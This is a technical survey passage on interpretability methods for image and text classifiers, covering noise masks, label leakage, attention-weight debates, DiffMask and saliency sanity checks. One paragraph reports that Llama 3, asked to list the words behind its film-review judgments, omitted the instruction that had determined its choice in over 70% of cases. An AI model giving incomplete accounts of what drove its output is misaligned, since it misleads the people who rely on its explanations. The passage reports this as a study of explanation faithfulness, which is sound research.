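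Averaging is another candidate, and it occurs whenever the mask network can't tell two images apart. Suppose the target network relies on the left pixel in half the images and on the right pixel in the other half. Replacing a share $a$ of either pixel subtracts $0.5a$ from the loss, but if the pixel is in use, it also adds $a^2$. A per-input mask then replaces 0.25 of the pixel in use and all of the other, so their importance values are 0.75 and 0. A mask network that can't distinguish the two kinds of image has to minimise the average loss for each pixel, $0.5a^2-0.5a$. It gives both pixels an importance of 0.5, which is wrong for every image. Likewise, a mask network that could recognise birds but not locate them would mark every part of the image where tails tend to appear.

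A more worrying possibility is that the target network recognizes the class from the mask's shape. A ship-shaped window surrounded by pieces of other photographs might look like a ship whatever it contains. To test this, one could put masks made for ships on photographs of other classes, fill in the rest with bootstrapped noise, and measure the average probability of "ship". If it is higher than with masks made for frogs, the shape carries information about the class. Grimm and colleagues didn't run such a test. Averaging seems to fit their results best, and limited capacity is the likely reason for it, but the results don't rule out an effect of shape.

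### Convolutional mask networks

Better designs produce much more detailed masks. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal use a U-Net whose first half is a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with fixed weights. The user specifies a class, and the network compares the features at each position with a learned vector for that class and suppresses positions that don't match. The second half of the U-Net turns the result into a mask.

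With $\tilde{x}$ for the image after replacement and $\tilde{x}'$ for the same image with the kept and replaced parts exchanged, their loss is

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(a)+\lambda_2(1-\bar{a})-\log f_c(\tilde{x})+\lambda_3 f_c(\tilde{x}')^{\lambda_4}$$

TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and $f_c$ is the probability of the chosen class. The third term favours a sufficient part and the fourth a necessary one. On ImageNet, the four parameters are 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3, the last of which is an exponent. Because the exponent is small, reducing an already low probability still lowers the loss substantially. Reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent.

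When training always supplied the correct class, the network ignored the class input and marked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supply a wrong class 30% of the time. In those cases they apply only the size penalty, so the best mask keeps nothing. They also replace the removed pixels with a strong blur half the time and a random colour with Gaussian noise otherwise, choosing at random so the network can't adapt its masks to one kind of replacement.

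The mask network trains on 250,000 images and then processes more than a hundred per second. When Dabkowski and Gal drew boxes around the important regions, 36.7% of them overlapped too little with boxes drawn by people. A VGG system trained on human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%. The mask network's result is impressive for a method without location labels, but its first half had already learned the same thousand classes. Masks made for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also looked very similar. The two classifiers may rely on the same regions, or the shared first half may find the objects by itself.

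Stalder and colleagues reduce this problem by training their Explainer from scratch. It uses DeepLabV3, a design for outlining objects, and produces a separate mask for every class in one pass. The loss favours masks that let the target network predict the correct classes from the kept pixels and leave it as uncertain as possible when given only the rest. It also penalises rough edges and large masks, including any mask for a class that isn't in the picture. The mask for each correct class can vary in area between a minimum and a maximum, because a bus fills more of a photograph than a bottle.

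To see whether the masks were specific to a class, they masked photographs of cats and measured the average probability of "cat", which was 72.8% without a mask.

| Method | Cat mask | Dog mask | Car mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Explainer's design with Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.6% | 59.2% | 36.3% |

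The low figures for the Explainer's dog and car masks are less informative than they look, because its training pushes masks for absent classes towards keeping nothing, and an empty mask would hide the cat too. Comparisons with hand-drawn outlines gave mixed results. On VOC-2007 with VGG-16, the Explainer labelled 74.6% of pixels correctly, more than any other method tested. On COCO-2014, a larger dataset, with ResNet-50, it labelled 65.3% correctly, less than the 70.4% for an empty mask.

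Dabkowski and Gal argue that a mask network can also be more faithful than per-input optimisation. A per-input mask can overfit to quirks of one image and then needs heavy smoothing, which blurs it. A mask network has to find patterns that work across many images, so tricks that depend on one image are harder to learn, though it can still learn tricks that work on every image.

### Label leakage

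Label leakage occurs when a classifier predicts the label from a mask's shape rather than from the input the mask leaves visible. It happens most easily when a mask network and a new classifier are trained together. Suppose pictures of two classes, A and B, all have a black border, and the mask network is penalised 0.01 for each pixel it keeps.

1. The mask network receives the whole picture and learns to recognise the class.
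2. For class A it keeps one border pixel on the left, and for class B one on the right. A fixed marker replaces everything else.
3. The classifier receives a single black pixel. Its colour is the same in every picture, but its position gives away the class.
4. The classifier learns that left means A and right means B, and makes no errors.
5. The total loss is 0.01. A mask that keeps 50 pixels of the actual object has a loss of at least 0.5, so training prefers the meaningless pixel.

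Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that this is the general outcome of joint training. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution keeps at most one feature. A digit image with 784 pixels has 785 possible masks that keep at most one pixel, and ten are enough to signal the digit, one for each. There are over 300,000 masks that keep at most two pixels, so a mask can also signal how uncertain the label is.

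Real methods come close to this. L2X, an earlier method that trains both networks together, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits from one pixel per image. Jethani and colleagues tested its masks with EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on randomly masked images. Each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the picture shows, so the classifier can't learn a code from the mask's shape. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the mask network using a classifier trained the same way.

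| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains both networks together, so the gap between the two methods is good evidence that separate training helps. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' masks for 50 chest X-rays by whether the parts left visible were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

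The 11.4% figure could partly reflect EVAL-X's unfamiliarity with single-pixel inputs. A random mask on 784 pixels keeps about 392 of them, give or take a few dozen, so EVAL-X practically never trains on just one. Jethani and colleagues got similar results from EVAL-X and 2,048 separately trained models, one for every possible mask, but their data had only 11 features. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since one black background pixel can't identify a digit.

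Retraining a classifier on the masked images, as the evaluation method ROAR does, isn't a remedy. The new classifier can learn the same code.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the fault more generally. Let $S$ be the set of parts a mask keeps, $u$ their values, and $E_S=1$ the event that the mask keeps exactly this set. The mask encodes the label $y$ if, for some masked inputs that actually occur,

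$$\Pr(y\mid x_S=u,\ E_S=1)\neq\Pr(y\mid x_S=u)$$

In the toy case, seeing a black left-hand pixel leaves the probability of A at one half, but knowing that the mask selected this pixel raises it to one. Not every mask whose shape reveals the class meets the definition. For example, a mask in the outline of a ship is harmless if the visible pixels already show that it's a ship.

The definition also covers masks that hide the part of the input that determined what they keep. Puli and colleagues made pictures with a colour on the left and two animals on the right. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. A complete explanation must keep both the colour and the relevant animal.

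When REAL-X was limited to one of the four patches, it kept the relevant animal and hid the colour in every picture. Its separately trained classifier can't read a code, but the mask network can still use the hidden colour to choose a better patch. If colours and animals are independent and equally common, the classifier gives the label "dog" a 75% probability when it sees only a dog. When that dog is in the relevant patch, the label is always "dog", so the average log-probability of the correct label is $\ln 0.75$, or −0.29. Always keeping the lower animal gives −0.56, because the visible animal doesn't match the label a quarter of the time.

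EVAL-X has the same weakness. Only a mask that doesn't encode can get the best possible score, but below that level an encoding mask can score higher than one that doesn't encode. In the experiment, the encoding mask, which hid the colour, scored −0.41, while the fixed patch scored −0.61. Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of parts gives beyond the parts' values. The penalty lowered the encoding mask's score to −0.87 and left the fixed patch at −0.61.

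The penalty is hard to estimate, though. With a penalty weight of 20, the drop from −0.41 to −0.87 implies a leak of 0.023 nats. Under the same assumptions about colours and animals, the true value would be about 0.22. STRIPE-X still ranked the masks correctly here, but it could miss a weaker leak.

Encoding doesn't require a trained mask network. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short film reviews and list all the words it based its judgment on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the review's two adjectives. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

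### When a frozen target network helps

A frozen target network can't learn that a left-hand pixel means A, which rules out the code in the toy case. It can still respond to patterns it already recognises, and a hole of the right shape can trigger such a response, as the sunglasses example showed. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but makes the classifier stop recognising the cat. A mask could presumably add false evidence in the same way.

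Freezing the target helps less if the mask network trains on the correct labels instead of the target's own output, because the mask can then improve on the target. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, train masks for accuracy on a frozen network that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. The typical error was 0.846 without masks and 0.831 with them. The improvement could be chance, since the dataset has only 1,128 compounds, or the masks may have removed distracting input. But some of the prediction may also come from the mask network, because its final layer allows values above 1 and so can amplify parts of the input as well as hide them.

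The Explainer trains on correct labels too. Stalder and colleagues chose them so that the masks would also cover objects the target classifier misses, and they assume the classifier is very accurate on its training data. In the supplement to *What You See is What You Classify*, they acknowledge that the Explainer may sometimes detect objects better than the classifier. But they also give an example of the Explainer following the classifier's mistake. The classifier gave a probability of over 60% to a bottle that wasn't there, and the Explainer produced a mask for it.

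A mask can omit the reason for its selection even when the target is frozen and the mask is optimised for each input. With a high β, a per-input mask for the coloured pictures could also keep the relevant animal and drop the colour. Fresh noise exposes this if the target uses the colour. Half the draws bring in the wrong colour, so the target uses an animal from the noise, which is the wrong animal half the time. The output therefore changes in a quarter of all draws. If the output hardly changes under realistic noise, the visible values are enough by themselves and the choice of parts adds little.

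### Which one to use

For up to a few hundred images, per-input masks are better. They take less total computation, follow the individual image more closely, and don't need a second network, whose own training might influence the masks. However, they must be smoothed and tested on new noise.

A mask network is the only practical option for thousands of images or for video. It should be convolutional and trained on the frozen target model's output, with new noise at every training step. If the classifier has to be trained together with the mask network, its accuracy can't be used to judge the masks, so they need to be tested with a separately trained classifier.

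A mask network's masks should also be compared with per-input masks on perhaps 50 images, with β adjusted so that both kinds replace the same share of the input. The comparison measures how much the output changes under new noise. If the change is 0.1 nats for the per-input masks and 0.8 nats for the network's, the network's masks are too crude to explain single images, though they may still show what the target relies on across a class.

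## How noise masks relate to attention mechanisms

Grimm and colleagues claim that noise masks uncover a latent form of attention in networks that have no attention mechanism. Whether this is right depends on what an attention mechanism computes and how closely its weights correspond to the parts of the input that noise can replace.

### What an attention mechanism computes

An attention mechanism turns several vectors into one by taking a weighted average. In a text classifier, an encoder (the first part of the network) turns each word into a vector $h_t$, its hidden state. The mechanism gives each hidden state a score $s_t$, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the hidden states with these weights:

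$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad h=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$$

The softmax function converts the scores into weights. Each score usually measures how well a hidden state $h_t$ matches another vector $q$, the query, which might represent a question about the text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) use two common scores: the scaled dot product, $h_t\cdot q/\sqrt{m}$ for vectors of $m$ numbers, and the output of a small trained network that receives both vectors.

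Take the film review "a dull film", and let each hidden state be a single number that is positive for praise and negative for criticism.

| Word | Score | Weight | Hidden state | Weight × hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 3 | 0.84 | −2 | −1.69 |
| film | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is −1.69, and a sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 0.16 that the review is positive. A picture of the weights would highlight "dull", and many readers would take that as the reason for the prediction.

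### The argument for latent attention

The LAN method rests on the premise that noise can replace whatever an attention mechanism filters out. Grimm and colleagues call attention "latent" when a network has no such mechanism but still depends on some parts of its input more than others.

If a part of the raw input has an attention weight of exactly zero and no other path to the output, replacing it doesn't change the output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but some sparse variants of attention do produce zeros.

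A word also affects the output through its attention score, and a replacement gets its own score. Suppose noise replaces "a" in the example with "superb", which has a score of 3 and a hidden state of 2. "Superb" and "dull" then get equal weights, their hidden states cancel out, and the probability rises from 0.16 to 0.5. If such words are common in the noise, the mask has to keep "a", even though the attention mechanism gave it only 4% of the weight.

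Hidden states cause a bigger problem, because most encoders mix information from different words. An encoder could move the −2 from "dull" to the position of "film", and the attention mechanism could put all its weight there. The weight on "dull" would be zero, even though replacing "dull" with "superb" would reverse the prediction. In the extreme case, the encoder writes the same vector at every position, so every set of weights gives the same average and the weights have no influence on the output.

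Having a noise mask doesn't imply that a model uses attention either. A linear classifier has a noise mask, as the earlier worked example showed, but it multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, whereas an attention mechanism computes new weights for every input.

The LAN objective depends on the target network only through the function it computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same best masks, even if only one of them contains an attention mechanism. A noise mask describes how the output depends on the input, but not how the network gets from one to the other. "Latent attention" is a reasonable name for uneven dependence on the input, but claims about internal steps need further evidence. This includes Grimm and colleagues' suggestion that their digit classifier first finds the digit and then identifies it.

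### The dispute over attention weights as explanations

In 2019, researchers tested whether attention weights explain predictions, mostly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Jain and Wallace used a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information about every word. They compared its attention weights with two other measures of importance: gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in output after deleting a single word. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

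| Data | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, deletion | Simple encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The simple encoder processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. Its much higher agreement suggests that mixing information across words is the main cause of the BiLSTM's low values, as Jain and Wallace suspected. They acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise to the rankings, but this should affect both encoders.

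Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights without changing the hidden states. In one negative film review, the BiLSTM gave a lot of weight to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction, and shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. For whole datasets, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The distance between the two sets of weights was often close to its maximum of 0.69. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, where a few words probably indicate the diagnosis and shifting weight away from them changed the output.

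Jain and Wallace conclude that attention weights don't explain predictions, since very different weights would have produced equivalent predictions, but they also note that a text may contain several sufficient explanations. Noise masks have the same problem, since the two-pixel detector had two equally good masks. Finding an alternative explanation shows that the original isn't unique, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

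In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the last layer. They used four datasets of reviews and questions, with five or ten classes each.

Removing the hidden state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the predicted class. One likely reason is that the input repeats information. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences.

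Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In all 16 models whose encoders mix words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and the class changed after far fewer removals. This again suggests that mixing is the problem. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance.

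Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the alternative weights. In a trained network, the attention weights come from a component trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text. Such weights are easy to find for a two-class classifier, because the search can adjust well over a hundred weights to reproduce a single output number.

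"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether classifiers needed attention by training versions that weighted every word equally. On two news datasets, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) fell by less than 0.01, so attention weights from these tasks provide little evidence about whether attention explains a model's decisions. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

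Next, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the originals. This worked, but the weights couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's without changing the predictions. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, they used the new weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives this network's F1 scores.

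| Where the weights come from | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the LSTM still scored 0.905 with the different attention weights, but the simpler network's score fell to 0.700 with the same weights. The gap arises because the LSTM mixes information across positions and can gather evidence at any of them, whereas the simpler network has only the individual words.

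Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights contain real information about which words matter. That seems right, but this LSTM may not have relied on the words that matter for the task. The original LSTM also processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so part of the advantage could be label leakage. Wiegreffe and Pinter leave open whether attention is an explanation, since that depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. The question we use a noise mask to answer requires a faithful account, which attention weights on mixed hidden states don't provide.

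### Later evidence from transformers

Transformers, the design behind current language models, apply attention in every layer, so their hidden states mix information from different words many times. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute mostly concerned classifiers, and extends it to models that generate text, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. Its experiments confirm that an intervention has moved 16 to 24% of the attention before checking whether the output changes as predicted. Without this confirmation, an unchanged output could just mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention.

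*Contribution Weights* (2026) compares attention weights with an alternative measure of each token's contribution. In token-removal experiments on language models, the alternative identified both critical and dispensable tokens more reliably than attention weights did, on mathematical problems as well as ordinary web text. High attention alone is a poor guide to a token's contribution, partly because "sink" tokens receive high attention but carry little meaning.

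In some models, attention patterns hardly matter for the output being studied. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Making attention uniform in five or ten highly ranked heads barely changed the score for predicting genetic perturbations (0.704 and 0.703, respectively). Switching off the feed-forward output in up to three layers had no effect either, so redundancy across the network fits the results better than the paper's suggestion that the relevant computation lies in other components, including the feed-forward layers.

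*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the shift from looking at attention weights to switching off attention heads. It overstates one reason for this shift by crediting Serrano and Smith with finding that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. When they removed single hidden states, a random one rarely mattered more than the one with the highest weight, and when it did, the difference was nearly always close to zero.

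### Predicting masks from hidden states

A mask can also be combined with information from inside a transformer. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) do this with a method called DiffMask in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They were motivated by a fault they call hindsight bias, where an input may turn out to be dispensable once the answer is known, even though the network used it to reach that answer.

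One toy example is a network that decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Searching for the smallest part of the list that gives the same answer as the full list leaves a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s is still more 8s than 1s. But the network is over 99% accurate, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

DiffMask trains small classifiers, which De Cao and colleagues call the interpreter, to predict from the network's hidden states which tokens it can do without. With the mask converted to a noise mask $a$ and a learned vector $b$ as the replacement, the masked token is

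$$\hat{x}_i=a_i b+(1-a_i)x_i$$

1. Run the target network normally and record its hidden states up to a chosen layer.
2. At each layer, let the interpreter vote on whether to keep each token. One vote against a token removes it.
3. Run the target network again on the masked tokens.
4. Adjust the interpreter and $b$ to keep as few tokens as possible while the output changes by no more than a set margin.

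The margin, which replaces β, is the change in output that the experimenter permits. Training adjusts the penalty for exceeding it. During training, the mask values are random and often exactly 0 or 1, so the method can remove tokens completely.

On the digit task, the interpreter keeps every digit when it has only the first layer, where nothing indicates which digits the question is about. With the next layer, it keeps exactly the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues also compared each method's importance scores for the hidden states with the correct scores, which they worked out by inspecting the network. The average divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.18 for Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck, 0.24 for Guan and colleagues' noise levels and 0.27 for exact search.

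This result depends on the interpreter being weak. An interpreter that could compare the whole list with the question would find the relevant digits by itself, even from the first layer. The mask would then reflect what the interpreter can compute rather than what the target network has computed by that layer. A LAN's mask network has this problem because it receives the whole input and doesn't use the target's hidden states.

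De Cao and colleagues also measured how often a trained mask is the smallest possible one. For film-review sentences of up to 25 words, they could find the true minimum by exact search. Masks optimised separately for each sentence matched this minimum in 33% of cases, compared with 9% for an older training method that estimates gradients by trial and error.

DiffMask shows that a token in BERT can receive high attention even when its input is replaceable. BERT adds special markers at the start and end of each text, and in one example these markers received more attention than the other tokens. They are replaceable as inputs to a sentiment classifier because BERT can infer them. But their hidden states are the most important ones, apparently because BERT uses them to collect information about the sentence.

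Hindsight bias is easy to see in question answering. When the question is where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, exact search keeps little more than the answer in the text, "Stanford University", and drops the question itself. A network that receives only those two words can hardly give another answer. DiffMask also keeps the question, the verb "practice" and the other place names. It can remove one of the wrong candidates, a hotel, only after 13 to 16 of the 24 layers.

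Per-input noise masks are prone to the same bias because they, too, look for the smallest part that preserves a known answer.

### Training the mask as part of the classifier

A mask becomes real attention if the classifier receives only the masked input. Grimm and colleagues suggested training the mask network and the target network together, possibly as adversaries, to encourage a particular kind of attention. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train the two cooperatively. Their method, SANM, uses a U-Net to produce the mask and a ResNet-18 to classify the image. It replaces the masked-out parts with Gaussian noise matched to the image.

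The classifier processes every image twice, with and without the mask. The training loss adds up five terms with equal weights:

- the classification loss on the masked image;
- the classification loss on the original image;
- a sparsity loss, which compares the distribution of mask values with a target distribution;
- a smoothness loss, the squared differences between neighbouring mask values;
- a consistency loss, the squared difference between the classifier's internal representations of the two versions.

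Formby and colleagues tested SANM on two sets of photographs and three sets of medical scans, with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the baseline. All figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | Baseline | SANM, original image | SANM, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 73.81% | 67.04% |
| ImageNet | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| Lung CT | 71.95% | 71.20% | 71.22% |
| Brain MRI | 88.16% | 87.07% | 86.02% |
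| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80% | 95.80% | 95.24% |

The classifier lost only 2.2 points on ImageNet, which is a good result given that it receives about half of the image. The ultrasound result is less informative because these scans have large black backgrounds. Replacing the background nearly satisfied the sparsity loss, so the masks often kept the whole central part of the scan.

The test with new backgrounds gives better evidence that the masks remove irrelevant information. Formby and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on beaches, deserts and other scenes. The baseline labelled 57.23% correctly, SANM without the mask 57.31%, and SANM with the mask 59.97%. In one case, the baseline classified a jay on a beach as a sea lion, while the masked classifier labelled it correctly. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult photographs, the mask didn't help noticeably.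 Accuracy was 2.09% with the mask and 1.98% for the baseline, a difference of about eight images.

They also ranked pixels by the mask and measured the probability of the predicted class while restoring or removing pixels in that order. The only other method in this comparison was occlusion. Over 500 ImageNet images, SANM and occlusion practically tied on restoring pixels, with average scores of 57.46% and 57.20% (higher is better). SANM did better on removing pixels, with 16.01% against 18.66% (lower is better).

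An ablation study on CIFAR-100 trained the system without some of the losses. The last column is the score for restoring pixels.

| Losses | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, masked image | Restoring pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 73.81% | 67.19% | 61.06% |
| Without sparsity | 74.92% | 74.92% | 27.35% |
| Without smoothness | 74.60% | 67.33% | 58.88% |
| Without consistency | 72.98% | 65.26% | 59.16% |
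| Without masked classification | 72.63% | 61.26% | 58.61% |

Without the sparsity loss, the mask keeps nearly the whole image. The mask is therefore selective because the experimenters impose this constraint, not because the classifier requires it. Formby and colleagues write that the smoothness loss also improves predictions, but both accuracies are slightly higher without it. The masked accuracy for the full system is 67.19% here but 67.04% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

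### What the claim of causal sufficiency covers

Formby and colleagues argue that the visible regions are causally sufficient because the classifier makes its masked prediction from the masked image alone. They contrast this with methods applied after training, which they say mostly show correlations. This contrast is too sharp, because replacing part of a frozen network's input and measuring the output is also a causal experiment, so an ordinary noise mask can establish sufficiency too. SANM's real advantages are that its classifier has been trained on noisy images and that the masked prediction can serve as the system's answer. Its main disadvantage is that it can't explain a classifier already in use.

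The argument also requires the mask to remove what it appears to remove, but SANM's masks remove many pixels only partly. The target for the share of each pixel kept is a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5. If a mask matched it exactly, about 39% of the pixels would keep between a tenth and nine tenths of their original value. Even pixels that keep a tenth or less can reveal a lot together. In a patch of 100 similar pixels that each keep a tenth of their value, averaging cuts independent noise to a tenth of its strength, leaving a signal about as strong as the noise. The classifier may therefore still receive a blurry version of what was in a dark region of the mask.

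Masks also keep more of the image than the target distribution specifies. The mean of the beta distribution is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, so the mask should keep 29% of the image on average. The reported average on ImageNet is about 50%. Formby and colleagues don't discuss this gap, but the equal weights of the five losses probably explain it. A mask that keeps half the image can have a sparsity loss of only 0.23, so keeping more lowers the total loss if it raises the probability of the correct class from, say, 0.60 to 0.76, even if the consistency loss doesn't improve. The target distribution therefore influences the mask's size but doesn't fix it, and anyone who needs masks of a certain size would have to increase the weight of the sparsity loss or fix the area directly.

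Joint training adds the risk of label leakage. The U-Net processes the whole image and the noise makes the mask's shape visible to the classifier, so the U-Net could encode the label in that shape. SANM's losses make extreme cases less likely, because the sparsity loss penalises masks that keep almost nothing and the consistency loss pulls the masked representation towards that of the original image. Neither loss rules out milder leakage, and Formby and colleagues report no test with a separately trained classifier.

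Sufficiency applies only to the masked prediction. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with and without the mask differs by 6.8 points, so the two predictions differ for at least 6.8% of images. Formby and colleagues recommend comparing the predictions for each image and treating a disagreement as a sign that something outside the visible region influenced the unmasked prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the classifier may reach the same answer from different parts of the masked and unmasked images.

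## Checking that a mask reflects the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly like those of some popular explanation methods. A mask that fits an object neatly is therefore weak evidence about the target network. Several checks give better evidence, and it makes sense to start with the ones that need the least computation.

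### Repeating the mask

One can retrain the mask from a different random start, with the same noise and β, and count the important patches that both runs share, as when comparing two kinds of noise. If they share only a few, one can round both masks and test each on new noise. If both masks preserve the output, the image has more than one sufficient part and each mask marks one. If only one mask does, the other run probably got stuck at a poor solution.

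The next check is to vary β. A larger β should shrink the important region without moving it. If 40 patches remain at β = 4 and 15 at β = 8, two unrelated selections would share about 3. An overlap of 14 means that the ranking of patches hardly depends on β. A low overlap means that a mask made at one β is only one of several possible explanations. It doesn't prove an error, because the smallest sufficient part need not lie inside a larger one. Grimm and colleagues show masks for single images at several values of β, but they don't measure the overlap or report repeated runs.

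This check can't detect a mask that ignores the network. An edge detector gives the same picture every time.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the explanation map again. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. They start at the output layer and work towards the input, which takes 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier. They measure the change mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when the pixels have the same order in both maps and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

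| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradients, Grad-CAM | changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | stayed nearly the same with all weights random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs changed at once, but the outline of the object remained |

In a second version of the test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normal network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights.

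Adebayo and colleagues mentioned methods that learn a mask, including Fong and Vedaldi's, but didn't test any. The closest evidence comes from *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), whose method optimises a small change to each image. As random weights replaced more layers of a VGG19 network, the map spread from the object to other objects and textured areas, then mostly disappeared. The comparison was visual and used a few standard pictures.

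A LAN's mask network receives only the image, so randomising the target network does not change the masks. The test therefore requires retraining the mask network on the randomised target before comparing masks.

A randomised classifier may also give almost the same output for every image. Noise can then replace the whole input, so the mask is blank. The method passes the check because a blank mask differs from the original, but this provides very little evidence about the original mask. The network with shuffled labels is a better comparison because it gives confident answers on the images it has memorised.

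The third difficulty is that the structure of the input can make masks similar whatever the network's weights are. Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the input's distance from a baseline, so if the baseline is black, a black background scores zero for any network. Likewise, a LAN mask rises to 1 for any network wherever black noise replaces a black background. If a digit covers 150 of 784 pixels and two masks order those 150 pixels in unrelated ways, the rank correlation over the whole image is still 0.985, and the mask appears to fail the check. The correlation should therefore be computed over the digit alone.

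The randomisation test can rule a method out, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the network's weights in some way. A program that used the weights only to seed random noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore reads too much into a pass when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Insertion and deletion curves

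In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) test whether a map correctly ranks pixels by importance to the network. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. For the insertion curve, they start with a heavily blurred image, restore the pixels in the same order, and record the same probability. Each score is the area under its curve. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

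In this invented five-step example, one curve ends at a blank picture and the other starts from the same picture.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Insertion | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step is 0.2 wide, and its height is the average of the values at its two ends. The deletion area is 0.2 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 0.245. The same calculation gives 0.725 for insertion.

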